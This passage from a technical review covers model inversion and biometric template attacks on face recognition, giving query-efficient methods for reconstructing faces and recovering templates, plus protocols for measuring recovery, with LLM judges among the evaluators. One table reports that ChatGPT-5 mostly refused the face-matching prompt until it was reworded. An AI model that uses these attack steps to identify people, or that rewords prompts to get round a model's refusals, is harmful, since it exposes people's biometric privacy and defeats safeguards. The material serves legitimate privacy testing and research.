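The columns of $E$ are the eigenfaces. Measuring the slope for each weight separately would still take 2,048 queries per step, so the method uses only two. It picks a random direction $u$, scores the faces on either side of the current one, and moves in proportion to the difference:

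$$\Delta c \;\propto\; \big[\, s(c+u) - s(c-u) \,\big]\, u$$

A single random direction is a poor estimate of the gradient $g$, but the errors cancel over many steps. For a small $u$, the difference in brackets is about $2\,g^\top u$. If the random directions have variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, the average step is proportional to $2\sigma^2 g$, which points along the true gradient. The number of queries per step no longer depends on the number of weights, although a search over more weights generally needs more steps.

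The method runs ten short searches of 500 steps each and continues the best one for another 15,000. The total is 20,000 steps and 40,000 queries per face, though the paper's section on computing resources lists 20,000 queries. The 2015 method would need 40,000 queries for its first two steps.

The researchers tested the reconstructions on benchmarks in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. They replaced one photograph in each same-person pair with a reconstruction. On LFW, a widely used set of face photographs, the attacked model (ArcFace) classified 99.78% of pairs correctly, compared with 99.83% for real photographs. FaceNet, which was not used in the search, classified 92.23% correctly, compared with 99.18%. On AgeDB, where the two photographs were taken at different ages, FaceNet's accuracy fell from 91.55% to 82.00%. These figures include pairs of different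 people, which contain no reconstructions, so the error rate on reconstructions is probably higher than the overall error rate.

Longer searches didn't help. ArcFace's score kept rising up to 45,000 steps, but FaceNet's levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 and could then fall, which suggests the search was fitting quirks of ArcFace. The method also needs precise similarity scores. Its target was a verification system, so the 40,000 queries are only a rough guide to how many an attack on a closed-set classifier would need.

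### Labels alone

When a classifier returns only a label, an attacker cannot tell whether a change to an image has brought it closer to the target unless the label changes. The attack in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* therefore searches for the centre of the region that the classifier labels as the target, as far as possible from any image it would label as someone else.

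It works on the latent code of a generator trained on public faces. First it generates random faces until the classifier gives one the target's name. It then tries 32 codes at a fixed distance $R$ from the current one, in random directions $u_n$, and moves away from those that get a different name:

$$\Delta z \;\propto\; -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n\,:\,\text{wrong name}} u_n$$

If the attack tried one code each to the left, right, above and below, and the classifier gave only the right-hand code a name other than the target's, the attack would move left. When the classifier gives all 32 codes the target's name, the attack increases $R$ by 30% and repeats the test. For a linear classifier, the average direction provably approaches the true gradient as $R$ grows. For a curved boundary, this holds only up to a certain radius.

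The attack accuracies below are for FaceNet64 classifiers trained on three datasets. GMI and KEDMI are the white-box generator attacks from the previous section. The score-only attack is the inversion network of Yang and colleagues, which turns a list of confidence scores directly into an image.

| Private photographs | Boundary repulsion (label-only) | Inversion network (score-only) | KEDMI (white-box) | GMI (white-box) |
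|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 75.67% | 1.67% | 82.00% | 32.00% |
| PubFig83 | 66.00% | 2.00% | 62.00% | 24.00% |
| FaceScrub | 35.68% | 0.50% | 48.00% | 19.00% |

The label-only attack did far better than the score-only one, probably because it uses a generator, which the inversion network lacks. Labels can't reveal more than scores, since anyone who receives all the scores can read off the label and run the label-only attack. The choice of generator also mattered. With one trained on FFHQ instead of other CelebA faces, the label-only result on CelebA fell to 46.00%. All these figures come from an evaluation classifier, so they may overstate how many faces a person would recognise.

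The published estimate is 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, or roughly 300 to 500 rounds of 32. A tester who follows the published stopping rule should expect to use more, because the search ends only after 1,000 rounds without an increase in $R$, and those rounds alone take 32,000 queries. Finding a starting face that the classifier identifies as the target takes additional queries, though one batch of random faces can supply starting points for many targets.

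Larger radii gave better likenesses up to a point. On CelebA, the evaluation classifier recognised 23% of the faces at the starting radius of 2 and 72% at a radius of 7.4. It recognised 80% of those that reached 12.6, but only 70% of the few that reached 16.3. An attacker has no photographs of the target to check against, so they can't tell when to stop increasing the radius.

The eigenface paper cites two later attacks. LOKT, from 2023, uses the target's answers to train a substitute model, which the attacker can then search without querying the target again. A 2025 method by Wu and colleagues is designed for attackers who can make only a limited number of queries. The 2022 results are therefore best read as a minimum for what labels alone can reveal.

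### From a stored template to a face

A class prototype draws on all the training photographs labelled with one name, whereas a template comes from one or a few enrolment photographs of a user. To recover that user's face, an attacker first obtains the template, from a leak or through queries, and then looks for a face that produces it.

The first stage, recovering the template, can succeed almost perfectly because the result is a list of numbers that a tester can compare with the original. The second stage, reconstructing the face, cannot be as exact because many different pictures produce nearly the same template. A claim of "perfect reconstruction" could refer to either stage, so it is worth checking which. For the face, Gomez-Barrero and Galbally recommend four tests, which compare the reconstruction with either the enrolment photograph or another photograph of the same person, on either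 the attacked system or another system. Of the four, a match with a different photograph on a different system is the best evidence that the reconstruction captured the person's face.

*LBFTI* concerns only the second stage, since its attacker already holds a leaked template and can collect others from the same feature extractor. The method splits a face into layers. Four small networks generate the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, a fifth generates the skin, and a sixth combines the layers and adds the hair and background. The sixth network receives the template again because the separate layers lose much of the person's identity.

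At a false accept rate of 0.1%, 95% of the *LBFTI* reconstructions from ArcFace templates matched other LFW photographs of the same person, compared with 63% to 70% for three earlier methods. Without the second copy of the template, the figure fell to 14%. On AgeDB, the full method reached only 33%, though some of that drop would also occur with real photographs because faces change with age. In a survey, 85% of participants found the *LBFTI* images more similar to the originals than the other methods' images, but the survey didn't measure how often a viewer could identify the person.

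### When everything stored has leaked

Encrypting templates doesn't help if the thief also gets the key. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* assumes the attacker has copied everything the system stores permanently, including any key. Websites prepare for such thefts by storing passwords only as hashes, which are scrambled values that are hard to reverse. Ordinary hashing doesn't work for faces, because two photographs of one person never give exactly the same template. A fuzzy extractor stores a hash together with public "helper" data, which the system uses to correct small differences between photographs before computing the hash.

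The helper data can leak information. Suppose a template is the single number 7.3, and the scheme corrects errors by rounding to the nearest multiple of 5. That multiple is 5, so the system stores the offset, −2.3, and a hash of 7.3. When the user returns, a new photograph gives 7.6. Adding the offset gives 5.3, which rounds to 5, and subtracting the offset from 5 gives 7.3 again, so the hashes match. But anyone who sees the offset knows the template is 2.3 above a multiple of 5. It could be 2.3, 7.3 or 12.3, but not 6. A real template has hundreds of numbers, and an attacker can rule out every candidate face whose template doesn't fit the stored offsets.

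The researchers estimated this leak for an existing scheme, using CelebA faces as the candidates. The attacker's remaining uncertainty fell from 3.62 bits to 0.024 bits, which is close to certainty. The first figure is low only because the dataset is small, so the size of the drop matters more than either number. They then trained a network on public faces and the protected records those faces produce. The network recovered faces from earlier schemes with a success rate of over 60%, compared with as little as 0.8% for some older attacks. This attack requires the stolen records and the ability to run the enrolment process on other people's photographs.

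Another scheme hides the template with fresh random numbers at each enrolment. Two enrolments of the same image gave enough equations to solve for the template exactly in all 1,000 cases tested. The calculation doesn't allow for re-enrolment with a new photograph, which would produce a slightly different template.

The paper proposes a replacement called Snapper-FE, which resisted every attack the researchers tried. Its security proof assumes that people's templates are hard enough to guess.

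### Accept or reject under encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compare two templates without decrypting either. Recent systems of this kind return only "accept" or "reject". *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2025) showed that an attacker can use these answers to recover the template if they can inject templates of their own. To do this, the attacker sends chosen lists of numbers straight to the matching module instead of showing a face to the camera, for example by taking control of the sensor. The attacker must also be able to use the feature extractor and estimate the system's threshold, but doesn't need stolen data.

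The attack relies on geometry. If a system accepts every template within a distance $T$ of the enrolled template $f$, the accepted templates fill a ball with $f$ at its centre. The attack finds points on the ball's surface and calculates the centre from them:

1. The attacker submits templates of other people until the system accepts one. This takes 100 attempts on average if the system accepts 1% of strangers, and 1,000 if it accepts 0.1%.
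2. From the accepted template, they move a distance of $2T$ in a random direction, which always leads outside the ball.
3. They test the midpoint between the accepted and rejected points, keep the half that contains the surface, and repeat. Twenty rounds narrow the position about a millionfold.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have 513 surface points $q_i$, one more than the 512 numbers in the template.

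All the surface points are equally far from $f$, so subtracting the equation for one point from the equation for another removes the squared terms and the threshold:

$$2\,(q_i - q_j)^\top f = \|q_i\|^2 - \|q_j\|^2$$

This leaves 512 linear equations in 512 unknowns. The total is $20 \times 513 = 10{,}260$ queries plus those in the first step, so 10,360 or 11,260 on average.

If the system returns exact distances, the attacker can skip the search for the surface, and 513 injected templates are enough. Hill climbing with injected templates was still far from the template after 4,000. The eigenface attack, which submits pictures, uses 40,000 queries and never recovers the template exactly. Whether the attacker can inject templates can matter as much as whether the system returns a score or a decision.

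Rahimi and colleagues tested the accept/reject attack on 300 people from LFW, then used a face generator to turn the recovered templates into pictures. The table shows how often the pictures passed at two false accept rates.

| Compared with | ArcFace template, 1% | ArcFace template, 0.1% | FaceNet template, 1% | FaceNet template, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment photo, same extractor | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
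| Another photo, same extractor | 96.3% | 77.3% | 99.3% | 95% |
| Enrolment photo, other extractor | 85.3% | 69% | 80.3% | 48.6% |
| Another photo, other extractor | 80% | 55% | 65% | 33.6% |

The recovered templates were almost exact, so nearly all the failures in the last row come from the second stage, which turns a template into a face. The researchers didn't run the encrypted version of the accept/reject step. This is an important gap, because the small numerical errors that such encryption adds could disturb a search this fine. When they tested an encrypted system that returns similarity scores, these errors made the recovered templates noticeably less exact, though still good enough to pass.

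The 10,260 answers amount to about 20 yes/no answers for each number in the template, which is how many are needed to specify it precisely when nothing is known about it in advance. But templates of real faces occupy only a small part of the available space. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, used this to reduce the number of queries to about 2,000. They collected fewer surface points and used a diffusion model to search for a face whose template fitted them. This version needs gradients from the feature extractor, so the attacker must have a white-box copy of it. The paper leaves open whether a similar extractor would work.

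With exact scores and well-chosen templates, about 50 queries were enough. Fifty linear equations can determine a list of 512 numbers only if the templates lie almost entirely within about 50 dimensions, so the query count may not hold for other extractors.

Neither paper tests an attacker who can only present photographs. They can't submit the exact midpoint between two templates, so the figures of 2,000 and 10,000 queries don't apply. Before using these figures, a tester should find out whether the matching module accepts templates from sources other than its own extractor, and how many failed attempts it allows. If an account locks after ten failures, the attack will usually end before the system accepts a template.

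### Fingerprints, irises and voices

Most published results for fingerprints start from a leaked template. Standard templates list the positions and directions of minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, in a public format. In a survey first published in 2020, Gomez-Barrero and Galbally report that fingerprints rebuilt from such lists matched the originals in over 90% of cases in one study and over 99% in another, at a false match rate of 0.1%. Both studies allowed several reconstructions per template, giving the attacker more than one chance. A later method used a generator to produce a single fingerprint, which matched the original print in 98% of cases and a different print of the same finger in 84%.

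These results show little about what a fingerprint system's scores reveal. Adler expected hill climbing to work on fingerprints too, but only with a different set of changes to the image. Adding an eigenface alters the whole image, whereas minutiae are small, local features.

One iris study in the survey used scores to guide a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best-scoring images. Its attacks succeeded 94% of the time at a false match rate of 0.01%. The scores didn't have to come from the attacked system, because many iris systems use the same basic method. An attacker who already has the person's template to compare against can run the search on open-source software and present the result to a commercial product. For hand shape, a search on similarity scores succeeded in 50% to 90% of cases at a false match rate of 0.1%.

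The evidence is most limited for voice. The survey's table of key results has no entry for it, and the 2023 adaptation of MI-Face to speaker recognition relies on gradients, so it doesn't show what an attacker could learn from scores or decisions alone. Rahimi and colleagues leave voice, fingerprints and irises to future work. Their geometry should apply to any system, including one for speaker recognition, that compares fixed-length lists of numbers by distance or angle. But an attacker would still have to turn the recovered template into speech, and experiments on faces can't show how well that would work.

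## Measuring whether a person has been recovered

A search can produce thousands of reconstructions, so testers usually count the successes with an automatic measure. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ten reconstruction attacks in *SoK* and found no consensus on which measures to use. The same attack has had a success rate of 91% on one measure and 28% on another.

### What the usual measures capture and miss

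The most literal measure compares a reconstruction with a photograph pixel by pixel. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, rises as the average squared pixel error falls:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{(\text{largest pixel value})^2}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio suits attacks that try to restore a blurred or partly hidden photograph, but even there it is a poor guide to identity. In *The Secret Revealer*, an attack that used a VGG16 classifier to help restore blurred faces reached 21.97 decibels, compared with 20.78 for a generator without the classifier, but its attack accuracy was 43%, compared with 6%.

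A search that starts from a name has no particular photograph to match, so the standard measure is attack accuracy, the share of generated faces that an evaluator identifies as the intended person. *The Secret Revealer* introduced this measure. The evaluator is usually a second classifier trained on the same people, and it must be accurate on real photographs. Many papers use Inception-v3, and the versions in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* correctly classified 96.53% of FaceScrub test photographs and 94.87% of CelebA ones. But accuracy on photographs is weak evidence of accuracy on generated faces, because the evaluator may share the target classifier's non-robust features and must assign every face to someone in its training set.

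Distance in a face-embedding space measures how closely a reconstruction resembles the target without forcing a choice between names. Struppek and colleagues passed each reconstruction through FaceNet, a public face recognition network, and measured the squared distance to the nearest training photograph of the target. The distance averaged 0.72 in their attack on a FaceScrub classifier. They compared this with 0.63, the average distance between two photographs of the same person, and took the small gap as a sign of success.

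That comparison favours the attack, because the attack's figure is a nearest distance and the baseline is an average. If a photograph is 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 away from three others of the same person, the average distance is 0.63 but the nearest is 0.3. Struppek and colleagues avoided nearest distances in the baseline because the datasets contain near-identical copies of some photographs. A tester could instead remove the copies, then measure the distance to the nearest training photograph from held-out photographs of the target and from photographs of other people.

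Some papers measure distance in the evaluator's own features, so the measure has the same weaknesses as the evaluator. In *The Secret Revealer*, neither the pixel search nor the generator recovered anyone. The pixel search's meaningless patterns were closer to the average of the target's photographs than the generator's realistic faces of strangers were, but further from the nearest single photograph.

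The protocol in *From Measurement to Mitigation* counts a reconstruction as a match if its similarity to the target passes a threshold on a recognition network that the attack didn't use. The threshold is set where the network rejects pairs of images of the same person at the same rate as it accepts pairs of different people. The protocol averages the results from two networks and reports confidence intervals. Testers who adopt it should also report how often each threshold accepts pairs of different people, because a lenient threshold makes every attack look more successful.

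Realism scores don't measure identity at all. The usual one, the Fréchet inception distance or FID, compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of image features in a real set $r$ and a generated set $g$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images using features from a network trained on everyday objects, without matching the images by identity. Lower values mean more similar sets. Struppek and colleagues found a distance of 21.51 between FaceScrub and CelebA, but 46.30 between their FaceScrub reconstructions and the target's training photographs. Replacing the reconstructions with CelebA photographs of other people would therefore probably have improved the score. They also point out that earlier papers computed FID only on images the evaluator had accepted,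 so an attack with few successes could still score well.

Another approach tests whether a classifier can learn from the reconstructions. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a classifier on them and tests it on the target's training images. The classifier has already learned the same categories from other images, so its score doesn't isolate what the reconstructions added. A high score also doesn't prove a visible likeness, because Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn to classify real photographs from patterns people can't see.

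### A multimodal model as judge

Ho and colleagues replaced the evaluation classifier with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose language model that accepts both images and text. For each reconstruction, they gave Gemini four real photographs of the target person and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. They expected Gemini to share fewer of the target classifier's weaknesses because it had not been trained for the same task.

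They first tested the candidate judges on real FaceScrub photographs:

| Judge | "Yes" to same person | "No" to different people | Refusals (same / different) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.84% | 95.59% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.51% | 94.55% | 0% / 0% |
| ChatGPT-5, original prompt | 17.50% | 23.04% | 79.83% / 76.86% |
| ChatGPT-5, reworded prompt | 95.19% | 93.32% | 1.94% / 1.11% |

Ho and colleagues then used Gemini to rescore 27 set-ups from earlier research. These covered five attacks on undefended models and four defences, with classifiers trained on FaceScrub, CelebA or photographs of dog breeds. Rescoring 71,880 images cost about $21. The evaluation classifiers had given attack accuracies as high as 98.73%, but Gemini rated at most about 80% of the images in any set-up as successful.

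The table shows five of the set-ups. Its last two columns split the reconstructions by the judge's answer and show how many in each group the evaluation classifier accepted.

| Attack, target and generator's training images | Judge | Evaluation classifier | Classifier accepts, if judge accepts | Classifier accepts, if judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play, ResNet-18, FFHQ | 28.37% | 91.39% | 94.68% | 90.09% |
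| Plug and Play, MaxViT, FFHQ | 30.19% | 79.48% | 84.84% | 77.16% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16, CelebA | 73.73% | 98.73% | 98.46% | 99.49% |
| KEDMI, VGG16, CelebA | 69.53% | 73.13% | 74.59% | 69.80% |
| KEDMI, VGG16, FFHQ | 38.07% | 42.47% | 44.31% | 41.33% |

### Working through one row

Suppose the first attack produces 1,000 reconstructions. The judge accepts 284 and rejects 716. The evaluation classifier accepts 94.68% of the first group, which is 269 images, and 90.09% of the second, which is 645. Adding the two groups gives its attack accuracy:

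$$0.2837 \times 0.9468 + 0.7163 \times 0.9009 = 0.9139$$

Ho and colleagues print the true-positive rate as 94.58%, which would give 91.36% instead of the published 91.39%. Their miss rate of 5.32% implies a true-positive rate of 94.68%, which reproduces the published figure.

The false-positive rate of 90.09% is the share of the images rejected by the judge that the classifier had accepted. Of the 914 images that the classifier accepted, the judge rejected 645, or 71%. The two percentages differ most when an attack usually succeeds. PLG-MI has the highest false-positive rate in the study, 99.49%, but the judge rejected only 26% of the images that the classifier accepted.

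A good evaluator should accept likenesses much more often than failures. In the first row the gap is less than five percentage points, and for PLG-MI the classifier accepted failures slightly more often than likenesses. In the last row, the judge and the classifier disagree on 47% of the individual images, barely less than the 48% we would expect if their answers were unrelated. The two totals in that row are close, so a tester who compared only those would miss the disagreement.

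The two measures can also rank models differently. The classifier's figure is 12 points lower for MaxViT than for ResNet-18, while the judge's is 2 points higher. For one ResNet-101 model, a defence that trains only the later layers on private photographs cut the classifier's figure from 84.69% to 34.17%, but the judge's only from 28.68% to 25.09%. A defence that removes some of the model's shortcut connections reduced the classifier's figure less, to 43.47%, but the judge's more, to 19.46%.

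### Why the evaluation classifier accepts failures

Ho and colleagues argue that many failed reconstructions are Type I adversarial examples that fool the evaluator as well as the target. To test this, they gave evaluators the failed reconstructions from the Plug and Play attack on ResNet-18 and an equal number of FFHQ photographs labelled with random FaceScrub names. The Inception-v3 evaluator accepted 89.04% of the failures and 0.94% of the photographs. A MaxViT evaluator accepted 73.95% and 0.22%. In a CelebA test with PLG-MI, the figures were 97.55% and zero.

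These gaps rule out chance, but partial resemblance may account for some of them. A closer control would use photographs of strangers whom the target classifier mistakes for the named person. If the evaluator also identified most of them as that person, ordinary resemblance could explain much of the 89%.

### Rescoring with an adversarially trained evaluator

Smith and colleagues rescored saved reconstructions with an Inception-v3 classifier that they had adversarially trained to rely less on faint patterns. This classifier was less accurate on real photographs than the ordinary evaluator, with 93.3% against 96.9% on FaceScrub and 83.4% against 91.2% on CelebA. The table gives the accuracy of Plug and Play attacks on three ResNet-152 classifiers per dataset.

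| Target classifier | FaceScrub, ordinary evaluator | FaceScrub, robust evaluator | CelebA, ordinary evaluator | CelebA, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Mild adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

On FaceScrub, the strongly trained model appears to leak about half as much as the undefended one when measured with the ordinary evaluator, but about twice as much with the robust evaluator. The order is different again by FaceNet distance, with reconstructions from the mildly trained model closest to the real photographs (0.758), followed by those from the undefended model (0.806) and the strongly trained one (0.849).

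The 36-point drop for the undefended FaceScrub model is far larger than the difference between the evaluators on real photographs. It also fits the finding by Ho and colleagues that the usual measure exaggerates recovery from such models. Ho and colleagues did not test adversarially trained models, where the usual measure may instead miss most of the likenesses. On CelebA, however, the undefended model's score rose by six points.

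Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator as ground truth. The robust evaluator may be biased towards reconstructions from robust targets because both models rely on similar features. The features it uses are more likely to be visible, which makes its results more plausible, but a visible feature such as a hairline isn't enough to identify someone. The study includes no human ratings, so it can't show which evaluator is closer to what people would recognise.

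### Can a multimodal model serve as ground truth?

Ho and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini, with people on 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups. Four people rated each image, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people accepted, but also 22.88% of those that people rejected. It had wrongly accepted only 4.41% of pairs of real photographs showing different people. Tests on real pairs can therefore seriously understate how often a judge accepts failed reconstructions.

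A second comparison with human judgement in the same paper gives false-positive rates of 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the evaluation classifier. The paper doesn't explain why Gemini's rate differs from the earlier 22.88%. Gemini did much better than the classifier, but the classifier's 43.70% is well below most of the rates calculated by treating Gemini's answers as correct. The sample mixes several set-ups and leaves out the 85 images that divided the raters, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those rates.

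A tester can correct for a judge's errors if they know how often it accepts likenesses, $s$, and failures, $f$. If the true share of likenesses is $\pi$, then

$$\text{judge's acceptance rate} = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

For the Plug and Play attack on ResNet-18, the judge accepted 28.37% of the reconstructions. If its error rates were the same as on the 215 human-rated images, the true share of successful reconstructions would be about 8%. Using 15.13% for $f$, the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts failures, gives 17%, and the error rates from real photographs give 27%. No single correction fits every set-up, because the error rates vary. With the generator trained on artworks, for example, the judge accepted only 1.56% of the reconstructions, which would be impossible if it wrongly accepted 22.88% of the failures there. The tester therefore needs to measure the judge's errors on a sample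 of their own reconstructions.

The judge's answers are at least fairly stable. Across three random choices of reference photographs, the average acceptance rate was 27.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points. Across three phrasings of the question, it was 29.19%, with a standard deviation of 3.21 points. Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.08%, close to the 28.37% for Gemini 2.0, although two versions of one model may make the same errors.

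Two judges from different developers can disagree even if both pass the checks on real images. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) used Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 to decide whether generated images showed the right character. On 216 real images of the characters, Gemma accepted all and Qwen accepted 215, though Qwen's score was expected because it had helped select those images. Neither accepted any of 120 images of the wrong character. Yet they disagreed on 868 of 5,750 generated images, and only Gemma accepted the image in 864 of those cases. Qwen agreed with a human rater 80% of the time, and Gemma did so 66% of the time. The experiment shows that a judge's accuracy on real images may not carry over to generated ones, although it did not involve inversion attacks.

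Celebrity datasets may also make a multimodal judge look better than it would be on private individuals, because a judge already trained on a celebrity's face may rely less on the reference photographs. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) reports reconstructing celebrities' faces from LLaVA, a public multimodal model whose training data included them. Shumaker and colleagues use vision-language models only for broad categories such as vehicles, because these models are weaker at telling similar classes apart.

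Sending an organisation's training photographs to an outside company's model also exposes the people the test is supposed to protect. A model that runs on the tester's own machines avoids this, though it may be somewhat less accurate.

### A protocol for measuring recovery

Before the attack, the tester should decide which people to target, how many reconstructions to make of each, and which reconstructions to score. If the tester then uses the target classifier to select the best images, they should report results from both before and after selection. The evaluators must not help choose the images.

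Several evaluators should score the same image files: an ordinary classifier, an adversarially trained one, a face recognition network that the attack didn't use, and a multimodal judge. Shumaker and colleagues recommend training the evaluation classifier on different images from those used to train the target, which for faces means other photographs of the same people. This reduces the influence of individual training photographs, but the two classifiers may still rely on the same non-robust features.

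Reporting the scores separately is better than averaging them, as Shumaker and colleagues do with their four measures of risk. An average of 46.3% and 82.3% would hide the disagreement that most needs explaining.

Each evaluator also needs controls, with the same cropping and resolution as the reconstructions:

| Control image | What frequent acceptance means |
|---|---|
| Held-out photograph of the target | The evaluator can recognise the person |
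| Photograph of someone who looks similar | The evaluator accepts general resemblance |
| Reconstruction of a different person, made with the same settings | The evaluator accepts generated faces too easily |
| Generator image made without the target classifier | Typical generator faces are enough to pass |

The third control is particularly useful because it has the same artefacts as a real result. If a judge accepts 30% of person A's reconstructions as A, but also accepts 20% of them as B, most of that 30% is not evidence of recovery.

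Human line-ups, in the format Fredrikson and colleagues used in 2015, should settle questions that automatic evaluators can't. The photographs should come from outside the training set, and the other people in the line-up should resemble the target in age, sex, hair and facial hair. Viewers shouldn't know which attack produced the image. Results for real photographs should be scored separately, which the 2015 line-up didn't do.

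The target should be absent from a substantial share of the trials, perhaps half. Otherwise a viewer who always picks the closest face can appear better at recognition than they are. Suppose viewers pick the target in 60% of trials that include the target, and pick somebody in 50% of trials that don't. If each line-up has five similar-looking people, they pick any given stranger in only about 10% of the trials without the target. The 60% rate is therefore good evidence of recovery, but an attacker who doesn't know whether the right person is among the candidates would still often accuse a stranger.

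People can't rate every image, so the tester should sample from each pattern of agreement between evaluators. In this made-up example, the ordinary classifier accepts 700 of 1,000 reconstructions and the robust one accepts 450:

| Accepted by | Images | Share that people match to the target | Estimated likenesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 400 | 70% | 280 |
| Ordinary only | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Robust only | 50 | 40% | 20 |
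| Neither | 250 | 4% | 10 |

The estimate is 340 likenesses, or 34%. Rating only the images that both classifiers accepted would have missed 60 of them. The report should also include the images the raters disagreed on, because discarding them makes recognition look more clear-cut than it is.

Finally, the margin of error should depend on the number of people targeted, not the number of images, because reconstructions of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. With the artwork generator, for example, Struppek and colleagues recovered characteristic features for some people and failed for others. If a test recovers 30 of 100 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%. Treating 50 images of each person as 5,000 independent results would wrongly narrow it to about 29% to 31%.

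## Working out what the image reveals about the training data

When people recognise the target in a reconstruction, the tester still has to work out how much of the likeness came from the training photographs. A convincing result has four possible explanations:

- It copies a particular training photograph that the classifier has memorised.
- It shows features typical of the person, which the classifier learned from all their photographs.
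- It shows features typical of the population whose faces the generator learned.
- It is an artefact that the evaluator accepts, although people wouldn't recognise the person in it.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly distinguishes attacks by whether they recover individual samples, class prototypes or the overall distribution of the data. Most attacks on classifiers are designed to recover prototypes. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, only two attacks on image classifiers recover something like an individual input, and both start from the model's output for a particular photograph rather than a person's name.

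Each explanation predicts different results when the tester changes one part of the experiment:

| Explanation | Compared with photographs of the person | If the tester retrains without the person | If the tester changes the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised photograph | Much closer to one training photograph than to held-out ones | The match disappears | Pose, clothing or background from that photograph may persist |
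| Features of the person | About as close to held-out photographs as to training ones | The likeness disappears | The person's features persist if the new generator can draw them |
| Features of the population | No closer than a stranger's face | The features remain | The features change |
| Artefact | People see no likeness | The evaluator's match probably disappears | The evaluator may still accept the result |

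A single image can combine several of these. The jaw might come from the person, the skin from the generator and the tilt of the head from one photograph, so it makes more sense to ask where each feature came from than to classify the whole image.

Pose, for example, is easy to misread. Yang and colleagues used a network to turn the classifier's scores into images. It always produced frontal faces, although the person's training photographs varied in angle, expression, background and lighting. This suggests that the network wasn't copying photographs. But it had learned to draw faces by training on pictures of other people, so it may have produced frontal faces regardless of what the classifier had stored.

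### Class averages and one-person classes

An early objection to model inversion was that it doesn't recover training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* argues that inversion produces an average of the features that characterise a class. It neither reconstructs a specific training record nor shows whether a given record was in the training set. In the paper's test, inverting a CIFAR-10 classifier produced ten unrecognisable images. The best, for the truck class, looked vaguely like an average of all the truck pictures. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) adds that an attacker could mistake such a meaningless prototype for sensitive information.

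The 2016 paper also explains that if every photograph in a face classifier's class shows the same person, their average is a recognisable image of that person. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) likewise states that inversion produces something similar to the training data only if all members of the class look alike. A prototype of a one-person class can therefore identify someone without reproducing any photograph of them.

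The more people a class contains, the more averaging dilutes each person's distinctive features. Suppose one person has a mole that darkens a pixel by about 100 of the 255 brightness steps, everyone in the class contributes the same number of photographs, and inversion returns the exact average. In a one-person class, the mole darkens the pixel in the inverted image by the full 100 steps. With 10 people it darkens it by 10 steps, with 100 people by one, and with 5,000 people by a fiftieth of a step, which an ordinary image file can't record. A prototype of "female" computed from thousands of women identifies none of them. Even if a generator turns the prototype into a sharp, realistic face, that face isn't evidence about any particular woman.

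A tester should count photographs as well as people. If one woman supplied 90 of the 100 photographs labelled "female, over 90", the average mostly shows her. If a class contains only one training photograph, the average is that photograph. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) makes a related exception to the objection for overfitted models where the training sample is the entire class.

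The objection that model inversion does not recover training records has held up better than the objection that its images are unrecognisable. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier later produced clear images, though not necessarily copies of any training image. This suggests that the 2016 images were unrecognisable partly because of the model and the search used to generate them.

The 2016 paper discusses an earlier attack that inferred patients' genetic markers from a model for dosing a medicine. The attack was only 4% more accurate for patients in the training set, because the link between the gene and the dose holds for everyone. By contrast, a face classifier's output for a named person describes only that person, and someone who wasn't in the training data has no output to attack.

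### Does a better classifier leak more?

*The Secret Revealer* argues that highly predictive models are inevitably vulnerable to inversion, and supports this with a theorem. The theorem allows for an attacker who already knows part of the face, for example from a partly covered photograph. If the attacker has only a name $y$, the model's predictive power for that person simplifies to

$$U_f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x) - \log p_f(y)\big]$$

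Here $p_f(y \mid x)$ is the model's confidence in the name $y$ given face $x$, and $p_f(y)$ is its average confidence in that name over the population. Predictive power is high if the person's face raises the confidence far above that average.

The theorem assumes that the attacker has a good estimate of $p(x)$, the distribution of faces in the population, perhaps from public photographs. The attacker combines it with the classifier using Bayes' rule:

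$$p_f(x \mid y) = \frac{p_f(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p_f(y)}$$

This is the attacker's best guess at what the person looks like. The true answer is $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of all photographs of that person. The paper measures the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Substituting Bayes' rule into its definition gives

$$D_{KL}\big(p(x \mid y)\,\|\,p_f(x \mid y)\big) = D_{KL}\big(p(x \mid y)\,\|\,p(x)\big) - U_f(y)$$

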